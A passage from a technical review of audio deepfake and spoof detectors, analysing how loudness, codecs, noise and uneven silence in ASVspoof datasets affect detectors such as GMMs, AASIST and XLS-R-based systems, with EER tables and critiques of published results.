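The GMM's EER was 8% to 9% in every loudness test, close to its baseline of 7.92%, because of its input features. Wang and colleagues describe the 2019 baseline as using 60 numbers for each window, made up of 19 cepstral coefficients and a zeroth one, plus the speed and acceleration of each. The 2021 baseline, whose code Shim and colleagues refer to, differs slightly. Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2021: Accelerating Progress in Spoofed and Deepfake Speech Detection*, list 70 filters instead of 20, an energy value in place of the zeroth coefficient, and an upper limit of 4 kHz for telephone and deepfake data. A constant gain has the same effect in both versions.

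Let $E_k$ be the energy in filter $k$ of $K$. The cepstral coefficients are, up to a scale factor,

$$c_n=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln E_k\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi n\,(k-\tfrac12)}{K}\right).$$

Multiplying the waveform by $a$ multiplies every energy by $a^2$, so every logarithm grows by the same amount, $2\ln a$. The coefficient $c_n$ then changes by

$$2\ln a\,\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi n\,(k-\tfrac12)}{K}\right)=\begin{cases}2K\ln a & n=0\\ 0 & n=1,\dots,K-1.\end{cases}$$

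The cosines sum to zero for every coefficient except the zeroth. The speed and acceleration values are differences between windows, so a constant shift does not affect them either. A gain therefore changes only one of the 60 numbers. Even that number gives the GMM little information, because the energy of speech varies by tens of decibels between a vowel and a pause in the same recording, more than the 18 dB range of the loudness alteration.

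This result is exact only if the saved file is a perfectly scaled copy of the original. The loudest target, −13 LUFS, is high for speech, and some peaks may have exceeded the largest value a 16-bit file can hold. Clipping them would have distorted the whole spectrum and changed the other coefficients too. The GMM's EER rose by at most about one point, so clipping probably had little effect.

AASIST works on the raw waveform, and its first layer consists of linear filters, so a gain scales the filter outputs by the same factor. AASIST does not take a logarithm, which would turn the gain into a separate, constant term. Its normalisation layers do not remove the gain either, because at test time they use fixed averages from training rather than the level of the current file. The network can therefore learn the level as a cue, and the features it uses to detect synthesis traces also change with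 the level.

RawBoost cut the small AASIST's inverted loudness EERs by more than half, probably because it scales down any distorted waveform that would overflow, which makes recording levels vary somewhat at random in both classes. A more direct approach is to bring all recordings to one level before they reach the network. *GLAD* (2026), which describes a new deepfake detector, names loudness, silence patterns and channel noise as cues that existing detectors overfit to, and standardises the energy of its training files. Scaling only the training files is risky, though, because the detector is then tested on levels it never trained on.

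### Four versions of AASIST

*Beyond Silence* compares four versions of AASIST that trained on unaltered data. Besides the full and the light version, Shim and colleagues tested the light version with RawBoost, and a light version trained on the 2015 and 2019 ASVspoof data together. The latter used sharpness-aware optimisation, a method that looks for parameter values at which the loss stays low even after small changes to the parameters. The table gives the EERs (%) when only the genuine test files carry the alteration:

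| Version | Unaltered | MP3 compression | White noise | Loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.83 | 9.07 | 31.08 | 5.33 |
| Light AASIST | 1.39 | 8.78 | 35.50 | 6.73 |
| Light AASIST with RawBoost | 1.59 | 3.96 | 13.27 | 2.38 |
| Light AASIST, two datasets | 0.99 | 3.63 | 8.24 | 4.09 |

Network size made little difference. The full version has 3.5 times as many parameters as the light one, but its EERs are similar, and slightly worse with MP3 compression. Changes in training had much larger effects. By the bell-curve formula, noise lowers the scores of genuine speech by 3.8 standard deviations in the full version and 3.7 in the light one, but by only 2.1 after training with RawBoost and 1.9 after training on two datasets.

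EERs can mislead when the baselines differ. With MP3 compression, the two-dataset version has the lowest EER, but only because it separates the classes better to begin with. Its genuine scores fall by 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 for the RawBoost version. For loudness, the RawBoost version clearly does better, with a shift of 0.3 compared with 1.2.

Part of RawBoost's advantage may depend on silence. After Shim and colleagues cut the longer silences from the training and test files, the two detectors were almost equally vulnerable to noise on genuine speech, with an EER of 34.49% for the light version and 32.35% for the one with RawBoost. With either MP3 compression or loudness normalisation, the detector with RawBoost was slightly worse.

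The two-dataset version looks robust, but Shim and colleagues tested it only after unbiased training. They used only RawBoost for biased training, so it is unknown whether a second dataset would protect a detector from noise that affects only one class of the first.

### The duplicated column in the 2023 results

In the 2023 paper, Shim and colleagues also tested an LCNN, which takes LFCCs like the GMM but has a neural classifier. Its results could have helped separate the effects of the features and the classifier on the difference between the GMM and AASIST. But the table lists the same EERs for the LCNN and AASIST in all 21 rows, in both the preprint and the conference version, so it can't be used for this comparison.

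The regression coefficients in the same paper differ between the two detectors. For mu-law encoding, the class distance $d$ is 0.346 for the LCNN and 1.760 for AASIST, and the bias coefficient $\beta^*$ is 0.475 and 0.236, respectively. With inverted bias, the predicted distance $d-2\beta^*$ is −0.60 for the LCNN and 1.29 for AASIST. The regression therefore predicts that the LCNN would rank most fakes above genuine speech, while AASIST would not.

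The EERs in the table are probably AASIST's, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the two networks or for judging the LCNN, including whether it tolerates loudness changes as the GMM does. The LCNN's loudness coefficient is only 0.010, but AASIST's is equally small, and that did not rule out a large effect.

Sahidullah and colleagues left the LCNN out of their 2025 article. Their table of regression coefficients repeats the 2023 values for the light AASIST without RawBoost, but their table of EERs is for AASIST with RawBoost. The two tables describe different networks, so they should not be read together.

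### Detectors with self-supervised front ends

Most strong detectors now use XLS-R or WavLM. It is reasonable to expect these networks to be more resistant because they were pretrained on a huge amount of varied speech, including noisy and compressed audio, whereas AASIST's own filters were trained only on the clean 2019 files. However, developers usually fine-tune the whole network with the same loss function, so training still reinforces any cue that predicts the label.

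No published study seems to have retrained a detector built on a large pre-trained speech network using data in which only one class had MP3 compression, added noise or altered loudness. The nearest experiment is the watermark study by Müller and Debus. Their two detectors of this kind, Nes2Net and TCM-ADD, did about as badly as AASIST, which has no pre-training, when the watermark moved from the fakes to the genuine speech. Pre-training did not stop Nes2Net or TCM-ADD from relying on the watermark, but a watermark is an unusual signal, and pre-training may help more with ordinary noise.

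The evidence on noise comes only from altered test files. Rubio and colleagues combined XLS-R with a graph network closely related to AASIST and trained it in five ways. They added white noise at 5 dB either to the spoofed files of the 2019 evaluation set or to both classes. The detection costs below are calculated from their costs on clean files and the relative increases under noise. A system that gives every file the same answer would normally have a cost of at least 1.

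| XLS-R detector | Clean | Noisy fakes | Both classes noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, 2019 data, RawBoost | 0.109 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuned, 2019 data, RawBoost | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned, 2019 data, broader augmentation | 0.203 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, RawBoost | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, broader augmentation | 0.261 | 0.20 | 1.65 |

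All five detectors contain the same pre-trained network, but their costs range from 0.02 to 1.65 with noise on both genuine and fake speech. Fine-tuning helped a lot on the 2019 data. When the pre-trained network was frozen, only the classifier could adapt to RawBoost's distortions, and noise on genuine speech caused most of the added cost.

Rubio and colleagues found that adding ASVspoof 5 training data increased the difference between genuine and spoofed files in the power of both speech and background. They suggest that the detectors learned to use this difference, and that this made the RawBoost detector trained with the added data very sensitive to noise on genuine speech. If so, this would be a case of a naturally occurring level bias affecting a self-supervised detector. But the new data also changed the speakers, microphones and attacks, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

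The broader augmentation included background noise at 8 to 20 dB, codecs, echoes and silence trimming. Detectors trained with it still did worse when both classes had noise at 5 dB, which is stronger than any noise in that range. White noise may also differ from the background recordings they trained on, a mismatch that probably limited RawBoost too. The broader augmentation also made the detectors far worse on clean files, so their detection cost rose by a smaller percentage partly because it started high.

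The classifier attached to the pre-trained network matters too. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová et al., 2026) compares three classifiers, each attached to the same WavLM model and fine-tuned with it on ASVspoof 5: AASIST; CA-MHFA, which pools the frames by attention; and SLS, which weights WavLM's layers. The researchers computed how much each moment of a recording contributed to the score, then listened to the most influential moments in 100 recordings. AASIST relied mainly on pauses and background sound, CA-MHFA on individual speech sounds, and SLS on word boundaries and the overall spectrum.

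They checked these impressions by changing the whole evaluation set. In one test, they replaced most of the WavLM representation of each pause with the average representation of genuine silence. In another, they reduced the loudest parts of each recording and then raised the whole recording by 10 dB, which flattens the speech and brings up the background. The threshold stayed where it was for unaltered files:

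| Classifier on WavLM | EER, unaltered | EER, pauses replaced | Fakes accepted, pauses replaced | EER, levels flattened | Genuine rejected, levels flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 4.06% | 5.08% | 99.99% | 6.78% | 8.38% |
| CA-MHFA | 5.26% | 5.32% | 5.50% | 7.67% | 11.93% |
| SLS | 3.98% | 4.54% | 47.01% | 7.32% | 9.82% |

Replacing the pauses made the AASIST version accept nearly every fake but barely affected the CA-MHFA version, even though both classifiers use the same front end. Some shift toward acceptance is unsurprising, since the replacement is itself a sign of genuine speech, but the gap between the two classifiers is large. AASIST's EER rose by only one point because the scores for genuine and fake speech shifted together.

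Flattening the levels hurt all three detectors, mostly by making them reject genuine speech. Flattening applies gain and also reduces dynamic range, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of loudness. Staněk and colleagues chose the change to imitate lossy codecs, because many of the recordings that all three detectors confidently misclassified were heavily compressed. Combining the three detectors' scores lowered the EER only to 3.77%, from 3.98% for the best single detector. The researchers attribute the small improvement to the detectors' shared weakness on compressed recordings.

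## Codecs and noise that are missing from both classes in training

Most training sets contain clean speech in both classes, but detectors are used on speech that has been sent over telephones and messaging apps or recorded in noisy rooms. Because codec effects and noise are missing from both classes in training, the detector can't learn them as a shortcut for telling the classes apart. The mismatch between training and use can still be large, and it rarely affects genuine and spoofed speech equally.

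### The same alteration in both classes

Sahidullah and colleagues measured this kind of loss on the 2019 logical access data, this time applying each of their five alterations to both classes. They altered only the test files, only the training files, or both sets. On unaltered data, the EER was 7.92% for the GMM and 1.59% for the light AASIST with RawBoost.

| Alteration | GMM, test altered | GMM, training altered | GMM, both altered | AASIST, test altered | AASIST, training altered | AASIST, both altered |
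|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 44.83% | 22.49% | 12.23% | 3.71% | 2.31% | 3.12% |
| White noise | 52.55% | 43.51% | 23.59% | 14.71% | 3.50% | 4.05% |
| Loudness | 8.70% | 7.73% | 8.22% | 2.31% | 2.31% | 2.98% |
| Non-speech zeroing | 65.10% | 11.62% | 31.79% | 1.62% | 1.54% | 1.62% |
| Mu-law encoding | 8.30% | 11.62% | 8.69% | 1.78% | 1.84% | 1.88% |

A GMM trained on clean speech is close to guessing on MP3 files, but its EER falls to 12.23% if it also trains on MP3 files. By the bell-curve formula, compressing the test files lowers the distance $d$ between the classes from 2.8 to 0.3, and matched training raises it back to 2.3. About four fifths of the loss therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test files. The rest comes from evidence the compression destroyed or the GMM could not model across so many bit rates. Matched training recovers less of the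 loss from noise, only about half for the GMM and a little under two thirds for AASIST.

The results in the table also contradict the linear model of scores that Sahidullah and colleagues use, which predicts the baseline EER whenever both classes are altered alike. That prediction fails here because compression lowers the GMM's scores for genuine speech much more than those for fakes.

The direction of the mismatch matters too. The GMM does better when it trains on MP3 files and meets clean ones (22.49%) than the other way round (44.83%), and AASIST shows the same pattern with noise. The compressed training files had bit rates of up to 256 kilobits per second, so some were almost identical to clean audio, whereas nothing in the clean set resembles an MP3 at 16 kilobits. Zeroed pauses are a special case, since they raise the GMM's EER to 31.79% even when every file has them. Much of the GMM's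 usual accuracy apparently depends on the sound in the pauses. (The GMM's 11.62% appears for two different alterations, and one of the two may be a copying error.)

AASIST did much worse on clean speech when noise or compression in only the genuine training files gave it a shortcut. Its EER rose to 71.02% with noise on the genuine files alone, but only to 3.50% with noise on both classes. With MP3 compression, the EER was 16.21% for the genuine files alone and 2.31% for both classes.

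### What a codec removes from speech

The simplest loss in a phone call is bandwidth. *Impact of Channel Variation on One-Class Learning for Speech Spoof Detection* (Arora, Arora and Rathore, 2021) gives the range of a traditional telephone call as 300 Hz to 3.4 kHz and a wideband call as 50 Hz to 7 kHz. If a speech generator makes its most obvious mistakes in the high frequencies of an "s" or an "f", a traditional call removes those mistakes.

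Codecs also save bits by simplifying fine detail. Uncompressed speech uses 16 bits per sample, while GSM, the original codec of digital mobile phones, uses 1.6. For every 20 milliseconds of speech, a GSM encoder sends a coarse filter that represents the vocal tract, the pitch, and a simplified version of the leftover signal that keeps only one sample in three. The decoder builds a new waveform from this description. Small irregularities from a vocoder are mostly in the leftover signal, so the codec discards many of them, and the decoder adds irregularities of its own.

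Low-rate codecs also distort phase, the position of each frequency component within its cycle. They do little to preserve it because the ear is fairly insensitive to it, but vocoders often make phase errors that a detector can use. The wideband codec G.722 distorts the audio much less. It splits the audio into two frequency bands and encodes each sample as a difference from a predicted value, at an average of 4 bits per sample, so its output follows the original waveform closely.

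A codec can make a detector less accurate by erasing synthesis traces from fakes, which training cannot restore. It can also do so by leaving unfamiliar marks on human speech, which a detector can learn to tolerate.

Lost bandwidth alone seems to do little harm to a strong detector. When Rubio and colleagues resampled both classes of the 2019 test files to 8 kHz, the detection cost of their fine-tuned XLS-R detector with RawBoost rose only from 0.004 to 0.005. But with a frozen XLS-R, the detection cost rose from 0.11 to 0.44.

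Before pre-trained front ends became common, Arora and colleagues trained a convolutional network on LFCCs of the 2019 data and tested it on speech passed through many simulated codecs at different settings. The EER rose with the share of lost packets, since the decoder has to fill in the missing audio, and was generally lower at high bit rates. Discontinuous transmission, which sends less data during pauses, harmed detection mainly at high bit rates. The detector did worst on satellite codecs such as CVSD, which usually has one bit per sample.

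Arora and colleagues trained their network with a one-class loss, which penalises genuine files whose cosine similarity to a learned direction is below a margin $m_0$, and spoofed files whose similarity is above a lower margin $m_1$. Genuine speech has to lie within about 26 degrees of the direction when $m_0=0.9$, and within 60 degrees when $m_0=0.5$. After training on simulated codecs, the EER on the 2021 telephone data was 22.75% with the looser margin, 23.86% with the tighter one and 26.67% with ordinary cross-entropy. Arora and colleagues reason that codecs spread genuine speech out, so a tight region excludes some of it. That is plausible, but the 1.1-point gap between the two margins is weak support because results vary so much between training runs.

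They also report that training on simulated codecs lowered the EER on the 2021 telephone data by 35.55%, from 33.36% to 21.50%. The 21.50% came from a combination of two networks, and the best single network reached 22.74%. Performance on simulated channels was also a poor guide to performance on real ones. One network trained on full-length recordings had an EER of 0.88% on simulated codecs and 37.56% on the real telephone data.

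### Telephone and media codecs in the 2021 data

In the 2021 telephone data, every channel has the same balance of speakers and attacks, so differences between channels come from coding and transmission. Liu and colleagues compared the ten best systems using a measure that combines the detector's errors with those of a speaker verification system. Detection was harder on the 8 kHz channels, and hardest on GSM, which has a low bit rate, and the public telephone network, where the organisers could not control the codecs. Calls from France to Singapore gave much the same results as calls within a local network, so distance made no real difference.

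Liu and colleagues call the overall loss modest. The best system had an EER of 1.32%, but it combined several networks and was trained on speech with simulated transmission codecs. Some attacks also became much harder to detect. For one voice conversion system, the median cost rose from about 0.4 without a codec to over 0.8 on the public telephone network.

Without such training the damage is far greater. *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026) describes a model for finding the synthetic segments within a recording, which trained on data without codecs or any added distortion. These are its EERs on the 2021 telephone data, averaged over three training runs, with the bit rates from Liu and colleagues:

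| Channel | Sampling rate | Bits per sample | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codec | 16 kHz | about 16 | 3.97% |
| G.722 | 16 kHz | 4 | 5.74% |
| a-law | 8 kHz | 8 | 14.64% |
| Opus | 16 kHz | 1 | 26.18% |
| Public telephone network | 8 kHz | unknown | 32.45% |
| GSM | 8 kHz | 1.6 | 41.85% |

Bandwidth and bit rate both seem to matter. G.722 reduces both only slightly, a-law mainly reduces bandwidth, Opus mainly reduces bit rate, and GSM greatly reduces both. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points for the public network, so the order of the worst three channels is uncertain.

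The light AASIST, also without augmentation, has an EER of 1.39% on the 2019 data, 12.18% on the 2021 telephone data and 21.8% on the 2021 deepfake data. The telephone data uses the same speakers and attack algorithms as the 2019 evaluation set, so the main difference is the codecs and transmission. In the deepfake data, most of the increase in EER comes from speech taken from the two voice conversion competitions.

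Liu and colleagues show this by changing the source of the genuine files while keeping all the fakes and all the compression. The best challenge system had an EER of 15.63% on the full deepfake set. Its EER was 0.55% when the genuine speech came only from the 2019 source, and 23.39% when it came only from the 2018 competition. Among uncompressed files, genuine speech from the competitions had the same drop in scores. Compression mattered less. Low-bit-rate MP3 was harder than high-bit-rate MP3, and Ogg was the easiest of the three formats.

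No system in the deepfake task had an EER below 15% on the evaluation data. On the smaller progress set, which teams could use to check their systems during the challenge, 23 of 33 systems had EERs below 10%. The progress set contained only speech from the 2019 source, so teams could not use it to see how their systems would perform on speech from other sources.

### The codec test of Rubio and colleagues

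Rubio and colleagues used the 2021 telephone data to test whether codecs harm detection because of a shortcut or a mismatch. They measured how much each codec raised the detection cost of their XLS-R detectors relative to the original cost. GSM did the most harm, with an increase of up to 4.06 times the original cost, and G.722 had practically no effect on any detector. Two fine-tuned detectors trained on 2019 data, one with RawBoost and one with the broader augmentation, had similar increases of 0.81 and 0.68 times the original cost.

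Silence affected the same two detectors very differently. Adding four seconds of digital silence before the fakes raised the detection cost by 63.7 times its original value for the detector trained with RawBoost, and by 0.49 times for the one trained with the broader augmentation. Rubio and colleagues infer that similar damage across detectors indicates a mismatch, because a channel effect harms every detector without depending on an association with the label.

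Their conclusion about codecs is probably right, but the design of the data is better evidence for it. The 2019 training files contain no codecs, and the 2021 test treats both classes alike, so detectors could not have learned to use codecs as a shortcut.

Uniform damage could also come from a shortcut that all the detectors share. They all combine XLS-R with the same kind of classifier and were trained on the 2019 data. If they all learned from that data to rely on a faint difference in background noise, a codec that changes the background would make them all less accurate. The two detectors performed differently on the silence test because the broader augmentation includes trimming silence, which weakened the silence shortcut. A shortcut that neither training recipe addresses would cause the same uniform damage as a mismatch.

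Mismatches do not always hurt detectors equally. MP3 compression of both test classes hurt the GMM far more than AASIST with RawBoost, although neither had trained on MP3 files. The increases Rubio and colleagues report for GSM also vary, with one (4.06) about six times another (0.68).

The broader augmentation also complicates the inference because it included simulations of the 2021 codecs. A detector trained with it should have had much less of a mismatch than the one trained with RawBoost, yet it did only slightly better. Perhaps the simulations differed too much from real calls, as they seem to have done for Arora and colleagues. GSM may also have permanently erased synthesis traces, which would be neither a shortcut nor a mismatch. Training on real GSM speech in both classes would help to separate these explanations, because any remaining drop in performance could not come from unfamiliarity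 with the codec.

### Codecs in ASVspoof 5

The ASVspoof 5 evaluation data has eleven codec conditions, seven at 16 kHz and four at 8 kHz. Wang and colleagues found that Encodec, alone or after MP3, was the hardest for detectors, followed by the 8 kHz codecs and then the conventional 16 kHz ones. Among systems that could not use outside data, the best had a minimum detection cost of 0.35 on Encodec speech, and the runner-up had 0.55. Where the rules allowed pre-trained networks, the median cost for the better half of the systems was 0.26 on Encodec and below 0.2 on everything else.

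Results for individual systems show how much codecs contribute to the overall error. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) reports that its system, trained with RawBoost, had an EER of 1.17% on uncoded speech and 5.02% on the whole evaluation set. The system did worst on speech coded with MP3 and then Encodec, and on speech coded with Speex at 8 kHz. *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024) reports a much higher overall EER of 25.3% for an AASIST without a pre-trained front end, even though its training data included noise, echo and recompression. That model's detection costs were 0.63 to 0.71 for Encodec and the 8 kHz codecs.

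Mixing codecs in one test raises the overall EER of a detector whose scores shift with the codec, even if the detector has no bias and separates the classes well within each codec. If $d=3$ for every codec, but half of the files in each class went through a codec that lowers all scores by 2 points, the EER for the whole set is 15.7% instead of 6.7%.

Two reports from autumn 2026 show that codecs are less of an obstacle for newer detectors. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports EERs between 2.88% and 3.49% for ten of the codec conditions and 4.48% for the other. EERs varied more between attacks, from 0.48% to 7.74%. In *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), Neural Defend, a company that sells deepfake detection, reports EERs from 0.03% for MP3 to 0.35% for MP3 followed by Encodec. That combination was also the hardest for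 the 2024 systems.

When codecs cause errors, detectors tend to mistake human speech for fake speech. The models in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) classified nearly all the ASVspoof 5 attacks correctly and failed mainly on genuine recordings. The paper attributes this to compression of only the genuine test files, but Wang and colleagues state in their description of the dataset that both classes were compressed. The result fits the earlier finding that degradation makes genuine speech look fake to a neural detector.

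Neural processing has this effect even when it improves the sound. In *AUDDT*, a pre-trained detector labelled 82% of genuine recordings as fake after a neural network had cleaned them up (speech enhancement), although the words and the speaker were unchanged.

### Recordings from outside the laboratory

Detectors have much higher error rates on speech from the internet, which combines codecs, noise, echo and unfamiliar generators. The four ASVspoof 5 systems that Wang and colleagues tested on other datasets had EERs of 6.85% to 14.71% on In-the-Wild, compared with less than 5% on the challenge data.

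More varied training speech seems to help. Wang and colleagues also trained a simple wav2vec 2.0 detector on several datasets. Its EER on In-the-Wild was 10.68% after training on the 2019 data and 2.50% after training on ASVspoof 5, which contains home recordings from many volunteers. The two training sets also contain different attacks, so the recordings may not explain all of the improvement. On Codecfake, a dataset of fakes from generators built on neural codecs, the EER stayed above 21% with every combination of training sets.

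Codecs, noise and echo are still difficult for recent detectors. *Speech DF Arena* (2025), a public leaderboard, found that simulated room echo raised error rates more than added music, noise or background speech did, with EERs of around 27% for two XLS-R detectors and 35.82% for one based on WavLM. *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026) tested a range of detectors on Russian speech. The lowest EER of any detector was between 13% and 24%, depending on the codec, and 29.2% with added noise.

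In the Russian test, a-law was harder for detectors than the low-rate codecs AMR and Speex, even though it uses more bits per sample. One detector, Arena-500M, did better when a codec followed the noise, with an EER of 36.0% on noisy speech and 21.7% on noisy speech coded with Speex. Codecs designed for speech may suppress part of the noise, or the detector may have trained on similar codecs. The order of difficulty on one dataset may not hold on another.

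The largest drops come from collections of deepfakes that people posted. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) gathered clips that circulated in 2024 and scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake clip as more likely to be fake than a random genuine one. The AUC of open-source audio detectors was on average 48% lower than on the academic datasets originally used to test them. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* cites EERs between 40.49% and 50.03% for eleven academic detectors on social media audio from the ML-ITW benchmark. At those error rates, a detector's ranking of the files is nearly useless, so a new threshold would not help.

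*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) cites results from the company Podonos, in which nine of eleven downloadable detectors were between 47.63% and 62.89% accurate. Neural Defend attributes the low accuracy to outdated training data, because most of these detectors learned from 2019 fakes that predate modern voice cloning. Neural Defend has an interest in this comparison, and the accuracies alone cannot confirm its explanation. One of the detectors labelled every clip as fake, which could also happen if a codec or noise mismatch pushed all the scores below a fixed threshold.

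## Uneven silence and other differences found in real datasets

Shim and colleagues put their biases into the 2019 data on purpose, but dataset builders also create biases by accident, because genuine and spoofed speech are rarely produced and processed in the same way. A genuine file starts as a microphone recording of a person in a room, which somebody later cuts and saves, while a spoofed file is the output of a program whose developers made their own choices about level, pauses and format. Sahidullah and colleagues list possible differences in the choice of speakers, sensors, surroundings, filters, analogue-to-digital converter and software. They helped build some of the datasets that other researchers criticised for such faults, and they call the criticism justified.

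### Clicks, tones and digital silence in ASVspoof 2017

The 2017 challenge covered replay attacks, in which an attacker records somebody's voice and plays it to a verification system through a loudspeaker. Both classes therefore contain human speech, and a detector should rely on the traces left by the extra loudspeaker, room and microphone.

In 2018, Chettri and Sturm reported in *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems* that some genuine files began with a run of samples that were exactly zero, while the replayed files did not. GMM detectors treated the zeros as a sign of genuine speech, and 60 milliseconds of them was enough to fool one. Another team had meanwhile reported an EER of 0% on both the development and the evaluation set. The organisers corrected the fault in a second version of the dataset.

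The second version had faults too. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, inspected all 4,724 training and development files by eye and ear and found these sounds at the start of recordings:

| Sound at the start | Genuine, training | Replayed, training | Genuine, development | Replayed, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt click | 36.4% | 2.5% | 23.6% | 0% |
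| Telephone keypad tone | 0% | 45.6% | 0% | 16.6% |
| More than 10 ms of exact zeros | 19.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The tones are left over from how the replayed speech was collected. The collectors joined many genuine recordings into one long file with a keypad tone at each boundary, replayed it, and used the tones to cut the result into separate files. The two classes also differed in when speech began. About 60% of the genuine training files had noise, music or silence in the first 300 milliseconds, while 69% of the replayed ones already had speech there.

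A click in a training file multiplies the odds that the file is genuine by about 15, by the same calculation used earlier for MP3. To test whether detectors used the click, Chettri and colleagues cut the first 100 milliseconds from genuine evaluation files that began with a click and that a detector had accepted. One convolutional network then rejected 23% of them, and four other detectors, including a GMM, rejected 7% to 12%. The tones had almost no effect. When the researchers cut the first 250 milliseconds from about 140 replayed files that had a tone, no detector changed its decision on more than three of them. So a detector may not use a feature even if it is strongly associated with the label in the training data. Chettri and colleagues suggest that replaying leaves enough other marks on a recording that detectors do not need the tone.

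They altered only files that the detector had already classified correctly, so the number of errors could not fall. This exaggerates small effects, but it cannot explain the large effect of adding a click before replayed speech. When they copied the first 100 milliseconds of one genuine training file, which contained the click, to the start of the replayed evaluation files, the GMM accepted another 48% of them and each of the two convolutional networks accepted another 41%. Two detectors that first condense a whole recording into a single vector accepted another 15% to 16%.

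The networks were probably affected more than those two because they repeat short clips to fill a fixed input length. The phrase "Ok Google" lasts about 0.8 seconds, so a network that needs four seconds of audio repeats it five times, along with any click at the start.

Chettri and colleagues then retrained the detectors on recordings cut to begin and end with speech. The EERs on evaluation files cut the same way were 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points higher than before, a rough measure of how much the edges of the files had contributed. The retrained detectors were harder to fool. Pasting the click onto every test file of both classes raised the larger network's EER from 14.6% to 18.0%, compared with a rise from 10.7% to 36.2% for its original version.

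### Different distributions of sample values

Clicks are audible, but other differences between the classes may not be. For example, the classes can differ in the histogram of a recording's sample values, formally called its probability mass function (PMF), which shows how often each of the 65,536 possible values occurs. Lapidot and Bonastre (2019), in *Effects of Waveform PMF on Anti-Spoofing Detection*, found that these histograms differ between genuine and spoofed speech in the 2019 data. Lapidot and Bonastre (2020), in *Effects of Waveform PMF on Anti-spoofing Detection for Replay Data*, extended the analysis to replayed speech.

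To measure how much the difference matters, they changed the sample values of the fakes until the histograms matched, a procedure they call genuinization. Let $F^s(k)$ be the share of samples in a spoofed file with value $k$ or lower, and $F^g$ the same function for genuine speech. The procedure replaces each sample of value $k$ with

$$q^*=\max\{\,q : F^g(q)\le F^s(k)\,\}.$$

The formula replaces each sample value in a fake with the value at about the same percentile in genuine speech. A sample that was larger than another never becomes smaller than it, so the waveform keeps its general shape. The replayed files needed an extra step, because one value was so common in them that the formula left gaps in the new histogram. Lapidot and Bonastre (2023), in *Genuinization of Speech waveform PMF for speaker detection spoofing and countermeasures*, solved this by splitting each of the 65,536 amplitude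 steps into 32 finer ones and choosing among them at random.

The 2019 paper tested the challenge's baseline GMM with constant Q cepstral coefficients, which resemble LFCCs but analyse low frequencies in finer detail. Genuinizing the fakes made the baseline perform 10 times worse, although it improved results in some other configurations. The drop does not prove that the GMM relied on the histogram itself, because genuinizing also distorts the sound, and the earlier tests on one class showed that added noise can raise a GMM's scores for fakes.

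In the 2023 report, Lapidot and Bonastre removed the non-speech parts of the files with a voice activity detector, software that marks where somebody is speaking. The histograms of the two classes then looked very similar. Pauses consist almost entirely of small sample values, so a class with longer pauses, or a different level of background noise in them, will have a different histogram near zero. The inaudible difference in sample values may therefore come mostly from differences in silence.

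### The length of silence in ASVspoof 2019

*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) measured the silence before and after the speech in the 2019 logical access data and found that it is much longer in genuine recordings than in many of the spoofed ones. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training recordings because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder, so the finished systems produce speech with hardly any silence at either end.

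A small network trained only on the duration of the silence at the start of each file had an EER of 15.12% on the evaluation set and was up to 85% accurate, without any information about the voice. On the development set its EER was 31.09%. Ten of the thirteen attacks in the evaluation set have a telltale silence duration, more than in the development set, so a developer who checks for this bias on the development files will underestimate it. The network also worked on the 2021 data, with EERs of 19.93% on the telephone files and 17.42% on the deepfake files used in the challenge's progress phase.

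They then trained three larger networks on a spectrogram-like representation of the audio. The networks received whole files, a random 2.4-second piece of each file, or whole files with the silence at both ends removed. A random piece may still contain silence, but it no longer reliably shows how long the silence was.

| Network | Evaluation EER, whole files | Evaluation EER, random pieces | Evaluation EER, ends trimmed | Development EER, ends trimmed |
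|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 5.87% | 24.68% | 27.23% | 8.83% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 7.48% | 20.02% | 26.27% | 0.68% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 8.33% | 19.05% | 27.28% | 6.21% |

Without reliable access to the silence, every network did worse on the evaluation set than the tiny network that knew only the silence's duration. The last column suggests why. The development set uses the same six attack algorithms as the training set, and the trimmed networks still detected those quite well. They made most of their errors on the new algorithms in the evaluation set. They had apparently learned features of synthesis specific to the six training systems, while a lack of silence was common to most text-to-speech systems, old and new. A shortcut such as silence duration can therefore make a detector appear to generalise to unseen attacks.

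Giving the networks the duration as an additional input did not lower their EERs, and Müller and colleagues presume that the networks could already extract it from the audio. Training on trimmed audio also raised the EER of RawNet2, a 2021 challenge baseline that takes the raw waveform, from 3.61% to 15.50% on the 2019 evaluation set. On the 2021 progress files, its EER rose from 10.38% to 27.39% for telephone speech and from 6.28% to 20.79% for deepfakes.

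### How much of the loss is a lost shortcut

Trimming silence removes a biased cue, but it may also remove useful evidence. Müller and colleagues point out that the silence in a recording usually contains faint room noise and traces of the microphone. A speech generator may not imitate these perfectly, so a detector can legitimately use them. The researchers object only to the uneven duration of the silence.

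Shim and colleagues went further than trimming the ends and removed every silence longer than 50 milliseconds, including those between words. They tested each combination of trimmed and untrimmed data on the light AASIST:

| Files without silence | EER, light AASIST | EER, light AASIST with RawBoost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39% | 1.59% |
| Test files | 25.14% | 27.79% |
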